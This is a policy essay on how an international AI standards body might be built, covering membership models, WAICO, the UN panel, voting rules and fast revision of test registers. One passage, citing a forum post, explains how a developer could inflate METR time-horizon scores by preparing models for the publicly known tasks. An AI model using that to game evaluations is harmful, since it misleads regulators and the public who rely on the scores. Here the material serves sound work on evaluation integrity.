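An AI standards body could be a club of like-minded states, a smaller group built around the United States and China, or an organisation open to every country. A club would probably agree fastest, but most of the world would have no say in its standards. A universal body would have the broadest support, but the few countries that host the leading developers could ignore it. Voting rules matter as much as membership, since a hypothetical vote of 30 to 10 among 40 states could pass a standard under some rules and defeat it under others. Two new bodies intended to be global have appeared since 2025, China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization and the UN's scientific panel on AI, but neither has set a test standard.

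### Three membership models

Fort's *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares these options. It considers which countries' AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI, should write standards together. Fort rates each group on whether it could keep up with the technology (responsiveness), whether enough countries and interests would stand behind its standards (legitimacy), and whether it would have the technical knowledge (expertise):

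| Members | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with other Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| A broad range of countries, as in SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for studying how models work inside |

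The Seoul signatories are the European Union and ten countries, including the United States, Japan and Germany. The argument for starting with such a group is that a safety threshold depends on how much risk a society will accept, and countries with similar values are more likely to agree on that. Some existing AI treaties work this way. In the preamble to its AI convention, the Council of Europe (2024) offers cooperation to other states that share its values.

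The argument for a core group that includes both the United States and China is that most of the leading developers are based there. If only one of them required expensive safety tests, the other's companies could gain by skipping them. Fort suggests that this group begin with standards that build trust, such as plans for responding to incidents, which two governments can compare without showing each other their models. But everyone else would have to accept what the two agreed, and the arrangement would collapse if either left.

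Advocates of universal membership appeal mainly to fairness. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres as saying in Shanghai that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Economic Daily, complains that developing countries have far too little representation and that AI governance is badly fragmented. Universal membership also has a legal argument in its favor, because a body with closed membership would not count as an international standards body under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade.

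Fort's ratings are judgements, and the low mark for a broad group's expertise is debatable. SC 42 includes the national bodies of the United States, the United Kingdom and China, so it can draw on many of the same experts as a smaller group, but delegations with much less experience have an equal vote. Fort also treats the three models as compatible, since the institutes could take part in all of them at once and keep the work consistent.

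### What has changed since 2024

When Fort wrote, only five countries had safety institutes, and their network had not yet met. By the end of 2025 the network had ten members. Nine had signed the Seoul Declaration but the tenth, Kenya, had not, so the network no longer quite matched the club in the first model. Germany and Italy signed the declaration but have no seats of their own, although the European Union has one.

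The club also became less united. The United States did not appear among the participants in the network's second and third joint tests. But in July 2026 all ten members endorsed the guide on running evaluations, which fits Fort's view that a club suits work on measurement. They have not agreed on a safety threshold, the example Fort gives for this group.

The American and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026. It could grow into the second model, but it has produced no standard so far. The third model has changed the most, because China has founded an organisation that competes with the UN's efforts to include every country.

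### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It aims to promote cooperation on AI and steer the technology in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

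The first signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries (Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*, 2026). None belonged to the G7 or the European Union (The Business Times' *Waico*). Eight more countries signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November there were 38 founding members.

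China ratified the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation on 6 November 2026 (NPC Standing Committee, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026), the first country to do so. Three days later a foreign ministry spokesman invited more countries to join and said China would continue working to get the organisation running, with a focus on practical cooperation and training for developing countries (Yicai, *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺*, 2026).

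Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. The date the agreement takes effect is less clear. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November 2026 for both that and the Russian decree, which may be a mix-up.

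WAICO's planned work is mostly about spreading AI. Klerk.ru lists sharing experience and technology, coordinating national strategies, conducting joint research and education, and using AI in industry and medicine. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a regional communications body, adds widening access to AI services and promoting safe and trustworthy AI. Neither the Chinese ministry nor Klerk.ru mentions test standards or certification.

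The ministry's announcement also leaves out the organisation's organs, its budget and how members will vote. If each of the 38 founders had one vote, China would have less than 3 per cent of the votes, although it proposed the organisation, hosts it and keeps its founding treaty. If votes depended on contributions, or if a small council took most decisions, China could have far more influence.

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, tried to locate the organisation among 15 AI agreements and institutions. Most of the team works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and the draft dates from June, before the signing. They scored how strongly each founding text emphasised certain principles, giving each principle 0, 0.5 or 1, and then calculated:

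orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

WAICO scored +2, the UN panel and dialogue 0, the network of safety institutes −1 and the EU's AI Act −2. Guey and colleagues conclude that no established institution combines membership open to all states, without a test of shared values, with an agenda that puts development first. They describe this design as a wager that many states will prefer an organisation whose only membership requirement is sovereignty.

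The scale is slightly biased towards this result because it adds three principles and subtracts two. A text that stressed all five equally would score +1 and look development-minded. One objection to the conclusion is that the ITU already admits every UN member and works to widen access to technology. Guey and colleagues reply that the ITU is a technical agency rather than a general rule-making body for AI. That is fair, but a technical agency may be more useful for writing standards.

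They also gave WAICO one point out of five for its machinery, meaning its charter, secretariat, budget, voting rules and defined membership. The signed agreement and the list of founders would now raise that score. The Business Times argues that the organisation can shape how countries use AI even without formal authority. For instance, it might train regulators, who would then tend to keep using the test methods they had learned.

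### The UN's panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It did so through General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы* (2025). A July draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), limited both to non-military uses of AI.

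The panel has 40 members. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call for candidates, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. They serve as individuals and do not represent their governments. At most two may share a nationality or an employer, so the panel must draw on at least 20 countries. Its main task is to review each year the existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, without telling governments which policies to adopt.

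The dialogue brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society. The resolution scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Participants exchange views and do not vote on technical rules.

In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the first 40 panel members by an overwhelming majority, though the United States strongly objected (*UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence*, 2026). The vote shows a limit of universal membership, since a large majority can create an institution but cannot make the country with many of the leading developers support it. American opposition does less damage to a scientific panel than it would to a certification scheme, because American researchers can still serve on the panel and it mostly works from published studies, while a certification scheme would need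 access to American models.

A standards body could use the panel's reports as evidence when deciding which dangers to test for. The panel couldn't set the limits itself, because its mandate doesn't include making recommendations.

### Standing for companies, evaluators and civil society

Companies know the most about their models and will have to apply the standards, so a body that excluded them would make avoidable mistakes. But they also have an interest in tests they can pass with little effort. The ITU handles this conflict by letting companies comment and object but not vote on a disputed draft. The IEEE lets them vote but limits each category of interest to a third of the group.

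Each country sends four delegates to the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for working conditions. Two represent the government, one represents employers and one represents workers, and each votes separately. An AI body could replace the workers' delegate with one for consumers and others affected by AI. This would give both companies and the public a vote, but governments would have to choose which association represented the public, and some would choose one friendly to them.

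Independent evaluators need a different kind of standing, because their most useful contribution is to show whether a test works, and that doesn't require a vote. The body could refuse to vote on a test method until two laboratories that did not write it had tried it and published their results. Developers should not be able to stop publication, as OpenAI could have done with METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. Evaluators have interests too, since more required tests mean more work for them.

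A right to comment is worth little to civil society groups that cannot afford to attend. The body could pay for a fixed number of places for them and require the committee to answer each serious objection in writing. It should also make every expert disclose employers and major clients. Disclosure would not stop a company from placing staff on five national committees, but it would let others see that it had.

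### One ballot under six rules

In this invented example, 40 states vote on a standard that limits how often a frontier model may help with dangerous requests. Four of them host frontier developers, and 25 are participating members (P-members) of the committee that wrote the standard. The 15 states outside the committee can also vote, as in ISO.

| | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| States that host frontier developers | 1 | 3 |
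| Other states | 29 | 7 |
| All states | 30 | 10 |
| P-members among them | 17 | 8 |

The result depends on the rule:

| Rule | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of states voting | 30 of 40; needs 27 | Passes |
| ISO's double test | 17 of 25 P-members (68%) in favour; 10 of 40 votes (25%) against | Passes |
| Ten votes for each host and one for each other state, simple majority | 39 of 76; needs 39 | Passes |
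| The same weights, two-thirds majority | 39 of 76; needs 51 | Fails |
| Two-thirds of states and a majority of hosts | 30 of 40 states, but 1 of 4 hosts | Fails |
| At most one objector | 10 objectors | Fails |

Three-quarters of the states support the standard, but under ISO's rule it would fail if any one of these 30 changed sides, because 11 of the 40 votes, or 27.5 per cent, would then be negative. If that state were a P-member, the share of P-members in favour would also fall to 64 per cent, below the required two-thirds. Each supporter therefore has a chance to demand a concession late in the process.

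Weighted voting is meant to stop other states from outvoting the hosts, but it would also let the hosts outvote everyone else. The four hosts have 40 of the 76 votes, so if they all agreed, they could pass a standard by simple majority against the other 36 states. If a two-thirds majority were required, any three hosts could block a standard, because they have 30 votes and blocking takes only 26.

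The choice of weight can also decide the result. If each host has *w* votes, the share in favour is:

(29 + *w*) / (36 + 4*w*)

If each host has three votes, the standard gets 32 of 48 votes, exactly two-thirds, and passes. If each has four, it gets 33 of 52, or 63.5 per cent, and fails. Governments could not decide on technical grounds whether a host deserves three votes or four, so they would have to bargain over the number, and each would know roughly whom a given number favoured.

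If a majority of hosts has to agree, the supporters must win over two of the three that oppose the standard. Any two of the four hosts can block it, even though they make up only 5 per cent of the states. The one-objector rule, which the ITU uses when a draft in its alternative approval process remains in dispute, is even harder to satisfy. Nine of the ten opponents would have to give way, whether or not they hosted a developer.

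Giving companies votes would change the result again. Suppose the 40 states used the labour organisation's system, with two government votes, one company vote and one public-interest vote each. If government delegates voted as their states do above, all company delegates voted no and all public-interest delegates voted yes, the standard would get 100 of 160 votes, or 62.5 per cent, which is short of two-thirds. But most countries have no frontier developer, so their company delegates might come from banks or hospitals that buy AI and want it tested. Seven yes votes from them would pass the standard.

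### Legitimacy, consent and the power to block

A two-thirds majority of states supports the standard, so it has a good claim to represent most countries. But three of the four governments whose companies would have to change their behaviour have rejected it. Those three may carry on as before, as countries did after they were outvoted on ractopamine, another safety question.

The standard could still have some effect on them. The 30 supporters could require any model sold in their markets to meet the limit, wherever it was developed. Companies might then apply the limit everywhere, as some American meat producers did when they gave up ractopamine to keep foreign customers. This works only if the supporters' markets are large enough to matter to developers. It also wouldn't cover a model that a company uses only internally, which can cause harm abroad if it escapes or someone steals it.

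A veto for the hosts would ensure that any standard the body adopted had backing where the developers are. But the least willing host whose vote was needed for a majority would largely decide how strict the limit was. Supporters of a veto can argue that powerful states have one in practice anyway. The United States lost the postal vote of 2019 and still got most of what it wanted, because it was ready to leave.

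But a government loses something by leaving, and almost nothing by using a formal veto. So it will threaten to leave only when it cares a great deal, but it could use a veto just to please a single company. This seems a good reason to let hosts opt out of a standard instead of letting them block it for everyone.

To give hosts a veto, an AI body would also have to define a host. A fixed list would go out of date, and the countries on it would be reluctant to give up their veto, just as the five permanent members of the UN Security Council have kept theirs since 1945. The body could instead adapt the rule in the treaty on safety at sea, which counts objectors' shipping tonnage as well as their number. It would count computing power in place of tonnage. The ten objectors in the invented ballot would be too few to block the standard by number, which takes more than a third of the states, but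 they could block it if they had half of the computing power.

Such a measure would adjust as the industry moved, but it would be hard to calculate. Ships are on public registers, while a developer may keep its computing capacity secret and rent it in several countries. It would also reward a country for building data centres, whether or not the country tested its models well.

### Different rules for different decisions

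A body can use different voting rules for different decisions. Under the high seas treaty, which entered into force in January 2026, members first seek consensus, according to allAfrica's *African States Must Help Write the Rules At the First BBNJ COP*. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can choose where to base the secretariat, but rules on sharing the benefits from marine genetic resources need a three-quarters majority.

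Membership also determines which groups can block decisions. African states hold 22 of the treaty's 104 seats. If every member votes, blocking a two-thirds decision takes 35 votes and blocking a three-quarters decision takes 27, so African states cannot block either on their own. If the 32 African states outside the treaty joined, African states would hold 54 of 136 votes and could block both.

For an AI body, the rules could follow the kind of disagreement that each decision tends to produce:

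| Decision | Possible rule | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| How to run a test | ISO's double test, after outside laboratories have tried the method | A minority delays a useful test |
| The limit for a safe result | Two-thirds of states, with a public opt-out | The hosts opt out |
| Who may join | Any state that accepts the obligations | States join just to swing a vote |
| Who may issue certificates | Approval after assessment by other members | Existing issuers keep out competitors |

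ISO's voting rule suits test methods because disagreements about them are often technical, and ISO requires opponents to give technical reasons. A flawed method also does limited harm, since governments can decline to use a voluntary test.

Safety thresholds involve a judgement about acceptable risk, so a government should be able to oppose one without pretending to have found a technical fault. The opt-out could work like ICAO's system of notified differences. In the invented ballot, the limit would pass, and the three opposing hosts could declare publicly that they would apply a weaker one or none. Other countries could then refuse certificates based on the weaker limit. This would exempt the states that matter most, but under a host veto there would be no agreed limit to compare them with.

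Admission should probably not require a vote. The Common Criteria arrangement for IT security admits new members only by unanimous consent. That may suit governments that already trust one another, but in an AI body it would let the United States exclude China, or China exclude the United States. Open entry would let members join just in time to vote on a particular draft, as late arrivals did in the ballots on Microsoft's document format. A simple remedy is to let new members vote only on drafts circulated after they join.

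A country that issues certificates carelessly can harm everyone who accepts them, so members could assess its laboratories and certification body before allowing it to issue them. This assessment would not affect the country's vote on standards.

### Extend an existing body or found a new one?

ISO and IEC have the strongest claim among existing organisations. SC 42 already has voting rules, documents in progress and both American and Chinese members, and governments can use its standards to meet their duties under trade law. Any national body could propose a frontier AI test there, and members would normally decide within 12 weeks whether to start work on it.

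Fort considers ISO and IEC more promising than the ITU because they are independent of governments and seem to have achieved real cooperation on technical AI standards. Fort also cites critics who say that the ITU's procedures are too weak to keep out poor or politically motivated proposals and that some large American companies have left as a result. The ITU's advantage is that its members are governments, which would make it a more natural place to set a limit on risk.

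Setting up a new organisation takes time. Almost a year passed between China's announcement of WAICO and a signed agreement, and China was still setting up the organisation four months later. Members of the high seas treaty will hold their first conference in January 2027, a year after the treaty took effect, and allAfrica expects them to create a secretariat, define committees and settle working methods there. Such decisions about how an organisation works can have lasting effects. In the World Trade Organization, a few large economies used to negotiate key texts privately and then present them to the rest. African ministers' protests against this contributed to the collapse of the Seattle talks in 1999.

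The case for a new body rests on jobs that the existing ones were not designed to do, such as giving governments a place to decide how much danger to accept, share secret evidence about a model or suspend a certificate overnight. Fort notes that ISO and IEC wait for members to propose work instead of setting their own agenda, and that they charge for most of their standards. Governments could fix both problems by making proposals and paying for free access, but adapting ISO to do those other jobs would be harder.

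Guey and colleagues also warn of what political scientists call competitive regime creation, in which states that dislike an institution's rules build another one. They see WAICO as an example. If the United States and its allies founded a certification body without China, China could ask WAICO to create its own, and a developer might need two certificates. Competition can also help, as they acknowledge in discussing earlier research, because rival forums can try different approaches. Trying different approaches is more useful while nobody knows which tests work than it will be once companies need a certificate to sell abroad.

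The Codex Alimentarius Commission is an intermediate model, with its own members and votes but run by two existing UN agencies. Governments could similarly create a small commission for AI limits and leave the rest to existing organisations. SC 42 would write the test methods, the government institutes would try them out, and national accreditors would check the laboratories. The commission would decide only which results were acceptable and who could issue certificates.

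The choice of which organization hosts the commission would be controversial. The United States objected to the UN's scientific panel, which suggests that it would also resist a commission inside the UN. China would have little reason to join a commission controlled by SC 42, which is American-led. Work on test methods can proceed before this is settled, because both countries already vote in SC 42.

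## How could AI standards be revised fast enough?

AI models change faster than any committee can rewrite a whole standard, but most of a standard doesn't need rewriting that often. Definitions and management rules can stay the same for years, while test questions and limits may need replacing within months. A body could keep its lasting rules in a core document and its tests in a separate register that members can change more quickly. Each change would still make new scores harder to compare with old ones, and fast decisions would leave small delegations little time to object.

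### How large the gap is

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single capability index. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model has led for as long since. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks.

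ISO and IEC need much longer to adopt a standard. If a committee uses every stage, its ballots and the consultation on the committee draft take 38 weeks in all. The ISO/IEC Directives also allow up to 50 weeks for other steps: 16 to prepare the text for the enquiry, 16 to prepare the final draft, 12 to send it out and six to publish the result. The experts also need time to write the first draft.

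The ITU's two Recommendations on assessing foundation models show how long real AI standards have taken. Their dates run from the day each entered the work programme to its approval:

| Event or procedure | Length in weeks |
|---|---|
| Median time at the top of Epoch AI's index | 7 |
| ISO/IEC ballots and consultation on a new standard | 38 |
| ITU F.748.44, 19 June 2024 to 16 March 2025 | 39 |
| ITU F.748.77, 22 August 2023 to 14 December 2025 | 121 |

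The comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, because a standard does not become obsolete whenever a new model takes the lead. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-5 Pro is only half a point ahead of GPT-5, and each score has an uncertainty range at least nine points wide. A test that worked for one would very probably work for the other.

### Which parts age

ISO/IEC (2023) published ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on managing AI, on 18 December 2023, before any of those 17 changes of lead. Its requirement that a company decide who is responsible for risks makes as much sense for a 2026 model as it did for GPT-4. National bodies still think it is worth adopting, and Slovenia's published it as a national standard in May 2026, according to SIST's *Information technology* (2026). Terms usually go out of date slowly too, although SC 42's 2022 vocabulary needs an amendment to cover generative AI.

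Tests become outdated much faster. In January 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI models can complete, expanded its test, raising the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). But its *February 2026 progress report* already describes the larger set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models complete so many of the tasks that the test can hardly measure their abilities. OpenAI's advice to use SWE-bench Pro also lasted less than a year.

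Limits go out of date when their tests change. If a committee replaces half the questions in a test with harder ones, a pass mark of 70 per cent becomes harder to reach.

### Faster routes under the existing rules

A committee can give a document a short stability date so that it has to review the text sooner, though this does not speed up the revision itself. A revision needs no proposal ballot, which saves 12 weeks compared with a new standard. The remaining stages take 26 weeks, or 12 if the committee skips the committee draft and the enquiry draft passes without technical changes. The committee can also start the next edition while the current one is still at the enquiry stage.

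A provisional document can be faster still. If the network of government institutes offered SC 42 its guide on running evaluations, the chair could start an eight-week ballot to adopt it as a Publicly Available Specification. However, the Directives do not provide for amendments to this type of document, so if one of its tests leaked, members would have to vote on a replacement document. Its six-year limit is also too long to keep it up to date, at about 45 times the median stay at the top of Epoch AI's index. Committees can amend a Technical Specification, but this type of document needs a two-thirds majority.

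### A stable core and a register of tests

A more thorough remedy is to split the standard into a core, which would contain the definitions, duties and reporting rules, and a register, which would list the tests with their versions and limits. The Universal Postal Union already keeps its code lists separate from its standards, and users can use an online system to ask for a code to be created, changed or closed.

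ISO and IEC have rules for standards kept as databases, which suit collections of items such as graphical symbols and definitions. National bodies vote on the database when a committee creates it. After that, ISO/IEC have a shorter procedure for changing its contents:

| Step | Usual length in weeks |
|---|---|
| The content manager checks and completes the request | 4 |
| Experts comment on behalf of their national bodies | 8 |
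| The manager revises the request | 4 |
| National bodies vote, using the double test | 6 |
| The manager publishes the change | 2 |

The total is 24 weeks, or 28 if the manager takes the full four weeks allowed for reporting the vote. National bodies spend 14 of those weeks commenting and voting, compared with 26 for an ordinary revision. If a request covers several items and only one is controversial, the manager can split the request so the others can go ahead. Editorial changes go straight to publication.

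A new AI body could save more time with tacit acceptance, which governments use to amend the treaty on safety at sea. It could replace the comments, the redrafting and the vote with a single eight-week notice, after which the change would take effect unless more than a quarter of members objected. With 40 members, 11 objections would block the change. The whole process would take 14 weeks, including preparation and publication. If the manager altered the text in response to an objection, the notice would start again.

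Here is an invented example for medical chatbots. The core might contain this clause:

> The laboratory shall test the system for dangerous medical advice, using the version of test MED-1 in force on the day testing starts. The report shall state the versions of the test and the system, the settings, the number of attempts and the uncertainty of the result.

The clause contains no questions and no limit, so it could stay the same for a decade. The register would contain the details:

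| Field | Entry for MED-1 |
|---|---|
| Version | 2.0, in force from 1 March 2028 |
| Previous version | 1.3, accepted until 31 August 2028 |
| Questions | 1,000 secret questions and 30 public examples |
| Fingerprint | A code computed from the question file, which changes if anyone edits the file |
| Marking | Two doctors check every answer that the software flags and a random tenth of the rest |
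| Limit | At most 10 dangerous answers |
| Access to the questions | Accredited laboratories and the review panel; no developers |
| Expiry | 28 February 2029, unless members renew it |

Members should vote separately on the limit. Otherwise a government that wanted better questions might have to accept a looser limit to get them.

### Review triggers and expiry

A test can become useless long before its review date. The register could therefore list events that oblige the manager to start a review:

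| Event | Possible trigger |
|---|---|
| Saturation | The best score on a test of ability passes 65 per cent |
| Faulty questions | A random check finds faults in more than 5 per cent |
| Leak | A secret question appears in public or in training data |
| Incident | A certified system causes harm that the test should have predicted |
| Disagreement | Two laboratories' results differ by more than the stated uncertainty |

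The score that triggers work on a new test has to be well below saturation, because the new test takes time to write. If the best score rises by five points a month and a new test takes six months, the committee has to start when the best score is 65 per cent to have the new test ready by the time it reaches 95.

An expiry date deals with the opposite problem, a test that nobody gets around to reviewing. The entry for MED-1 lasts a year, and then members decide whether to renew it. Opponents could get rid of a good test by blocking its renewal. If renewal needed a two-thirds majority, 14 of 40 members could do this, so a simple majority would be safer. A law that requires a certificate should also cover any gap after a test expires, perhaps by letting laboratories use the last version for another three months.

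If a law cites "the version in force" of a standard instead of a numbered version, revisions apply immediately, but legislators have agreed in advance to tests they have not seen.

### An emergency change, step by step

Suppose that somebody posts some of MED-1's questions online:

1. On Monday 5 June 2028, a laboratory finds 120 of the 1,000 questions on a public forum and tells the register's manager.
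2. On Tuesday, a second laboratory confirms the leak. The manager suspends version 2.0, and laboratories stop issuing results from it. They can still use version 1.3 if it does not contain the leaked questions.
3. On Thursday, a panel of five experts from different countries votes on a reserve set of questions that reviewers had checked the year before. With at least four votes in favour, it becomes version 2.1.
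4. The manager sends all 40 members the reasons that day, and they have until 6 July to object. If 11 object, version 2.1 lapses, but version 2.0 remains suspended.
5. The manager also starts an ordinary change request. Version 2.1 expires on 4 January 2029, 30 weeks after the panel's decision, unless members have confirmed it. This leaves enough time for the 24 to 28 weeks of the database procedure.

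The panel could suspend a test or bring in a reserve set, but it could not change the limit or the core. If it could, a developer whose model had just failed might press it to declare an emergency and relax the limit.

ISO and IEC could not fix a leaked question by issuing a correction. The question was sound when the committee approved it, and the Directives do not allow corrections to update outdated information. A maintenance agency could fix it, but only if the technical management board had specifically authorised it to make such changes.

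### What happens to the old scores

Correcting a test improves it but makes new results no longer comparable with earlier ones. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, is a recent example. In a notice dated 11 May 2026 in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI warned that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It held back new scores until people had checked the problems.

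The corrected set came out 32 days later. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports errors in 42 per cent of the original 350 problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 of them and removed another 12. It kept the first version available so researchers can see what changed.

Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, relaying Epoch AI's posts, reports that scores rose while the rankings stayed broadly similar. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the new version shows a significant increase in AI's mathematical abilities. Some of the increase may come from better models and some from a better answer key. To separate the two, testers have to run the same model on both versions.

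This matters when a rule depends on the score. Suppose a model solved 160 of the original 350 problems, or 46 per cent. The correction removes 12 problems, including five the model solved, and shows that 30 of its "wrong" answers were right. Its new score is 185 out of 338, or 55 per cent. If a law required extra safeguards above 50 per cent, the model would now need them, although the model itself had not changed. A limit should therefore apply to one version of a test, and the body should reconsider the limit whenever the test changes.

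METR corrected a different kind of error in March 2026. To estimate a model's time horizon, it uses a formula equivalent to this one:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon and *β* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50 per cent. The old calculation contained an extra term that pulled *β* towards zero, which made the curves too flat. A strong model completes most of METR's tasks, so its curve falls to 50 per cent only near or beyond the longest ones. Flattening that curve lengthened the estimated horizon.

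The fix lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20 per cent and affected earlier models less, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). METR could apply it to existing results without rerunning any model. A standards body should therefore require laboratories to keep the result of every attempt as well as the final score.

### Connecting the old scale to the new one

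A body that changes the tasks in an evaluation has to run models again. In its January 2026 update, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, so 102 of the 228 tasks in the updated set were unchanged. It re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and some needed different software or had never been close to the frontier.

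The results moved in different directions. These figures, in minutes, predate the March fix:

| Model | Old tasks | New tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |

No single conversion factor could turn the old scores into new ones. Progress since 2023 also appeared faster after the update, with the time horizon doubling about every 131 days on the new tasks, compared with about every 165 days on the old ones. METR attributes this difference mainly to the choice of tasks. For the trend since 2019, it combined old estimates for the earliest models with new estimates for later ones, and disclosed this.

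METR also switched test software in that update. To measure the effect, it ran five models on the old tasks with both programs. Two did significantly better with the old software, but METR concluded that the switch explained only a small share of the differences. A standards body could change one thing at a time, or at least test each change separately.

During an overlap period, laboratories accept both the old and new versions and run a few reference models on each. For MED-1 the overlap lasts six months, so a developer halfway through an assessment can finish it. The body could also require developers to keep certified models available to laboratories, perhaps for as long as the certificate lasts, since laboratories cannot retest a model that has been withdrawn.

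Re-running 14 models would cost about $365,000 if each run cost $26,100, as GPT-6 Astra's maximum-effort run on ARC-AGI-3 did with the standard software. It would also take staff away from testing new models. METR already warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that limited capacity may lead it to delay measurements or skip some releases.

Version labels take little work by comparison, but they have to cover everything that can change a score. METR's tracker distinguishes Time Horizon 1.0 from 1.1, but METR did not give the March fix its own number. Anyone who finds a "Time Horizon 1.1" result in an old article therefore needs the result's date to know whether it includes the fix. A label with three numbers could identify the questions, the marking rules and the calculation separately.

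A standard that uses a capability index also needs to specify the date of the scores. Epoch AI calculates all the scores in its index together, so a model's score can shift slightly when results for other models are added. This is reasonable for tracking progress but makes the index a poor basis for a legal limit.

### Who checks secret questions?

Testers keep questions secret so that developers cannot train models on them, but knowing just the topics can also help a developer, sometimes unintentionally. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that METR's data had only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, which was the important range in 2025. The topics of those tasks were public, and a developer that prepared a model for three of them could raise its success rate in that range by up to 21 percentage points.

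Public tasks can also create suspicion when nobody has cheated. About 15 per cent of METR's tasks are public. When METR left them out, most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 10 per cent, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from almost 12 hours to just over seven. Nearly all of the drop came from a handful of research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thought the model scored highly because it is good at that kind of work. Outsiders cannot easily check this.

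Secrecy makes faulty questions harder to find, though. Epoch AI has published only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems, so most mathematicians cannot look for mistakes in the rest. Access can be unequal too. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to part of it.

A standards body could appoint a review panel from several countries, whose members neither write the questions nor work for a developer. Two members would solve each question independently before it entered the register. The panel could use AI to look for errors, as Epoch AI did, but should run the model on its own computers so that the model's developer doesn't see the questions. National bodies would vote on the panel's report and the public examples without seeing the unpublished questions.

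The panel could also make mistakes or favour its members' countries. The body could reduce these risks by replacing a third of the questions every year and publishing the retired ones. Anyone could then check them, and if many were faulty, the body could correct past results and replace the panel. The questions it kept would help laboratories compare one year's version with the next.

### Does speed weaken consent?

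Frequent revisions would favor large companies, which can assign an employee to study every proposed change. A small country's delegate may also be responsible for standards on toys and batteries. If the register had 50 tests and each changed twice a year, members would get 100 notices a year, about two a week. Under tacit acceptance, they would agree by default to every change they did not have time to read. Charities that struggle to find five hours a week for standards work would have even less influence, and small developers would have to pay for new tests more often.

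But slow revision has similar effects. A large company has more staff to tune its models to an old test, and it benefits if the public keeps trusting the result. A country with few experts would struggle to notice that the test has stopped working. Changes to the core would also still go through the full procedure, so nobody could use a register notice to impose a new duty.

The body could reduce the burden on members by publishing ordinary changes together on two fixed dates a year. Each set could come with a short explanation and an independent laboratory's report on whether the new version works. The body could also pay for experts to advise delegations that have none, and let a member that objects keep using the previous version for six months, provided its certificates show which version it used.

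These measures would help, but they would not give a delegate with five hours a week the same influence as a company with a full-time team. Members would mostly consent to the procedure rather than to each change. That seems acceptable for replacing leaked or faulty questions, because members share an interest in a test that works. It is much harder to justify for changing limits, because a government that says nothing has not agreed to accept more risk. Changing a limit should therefore require an active vote, even if that takes several months longer.
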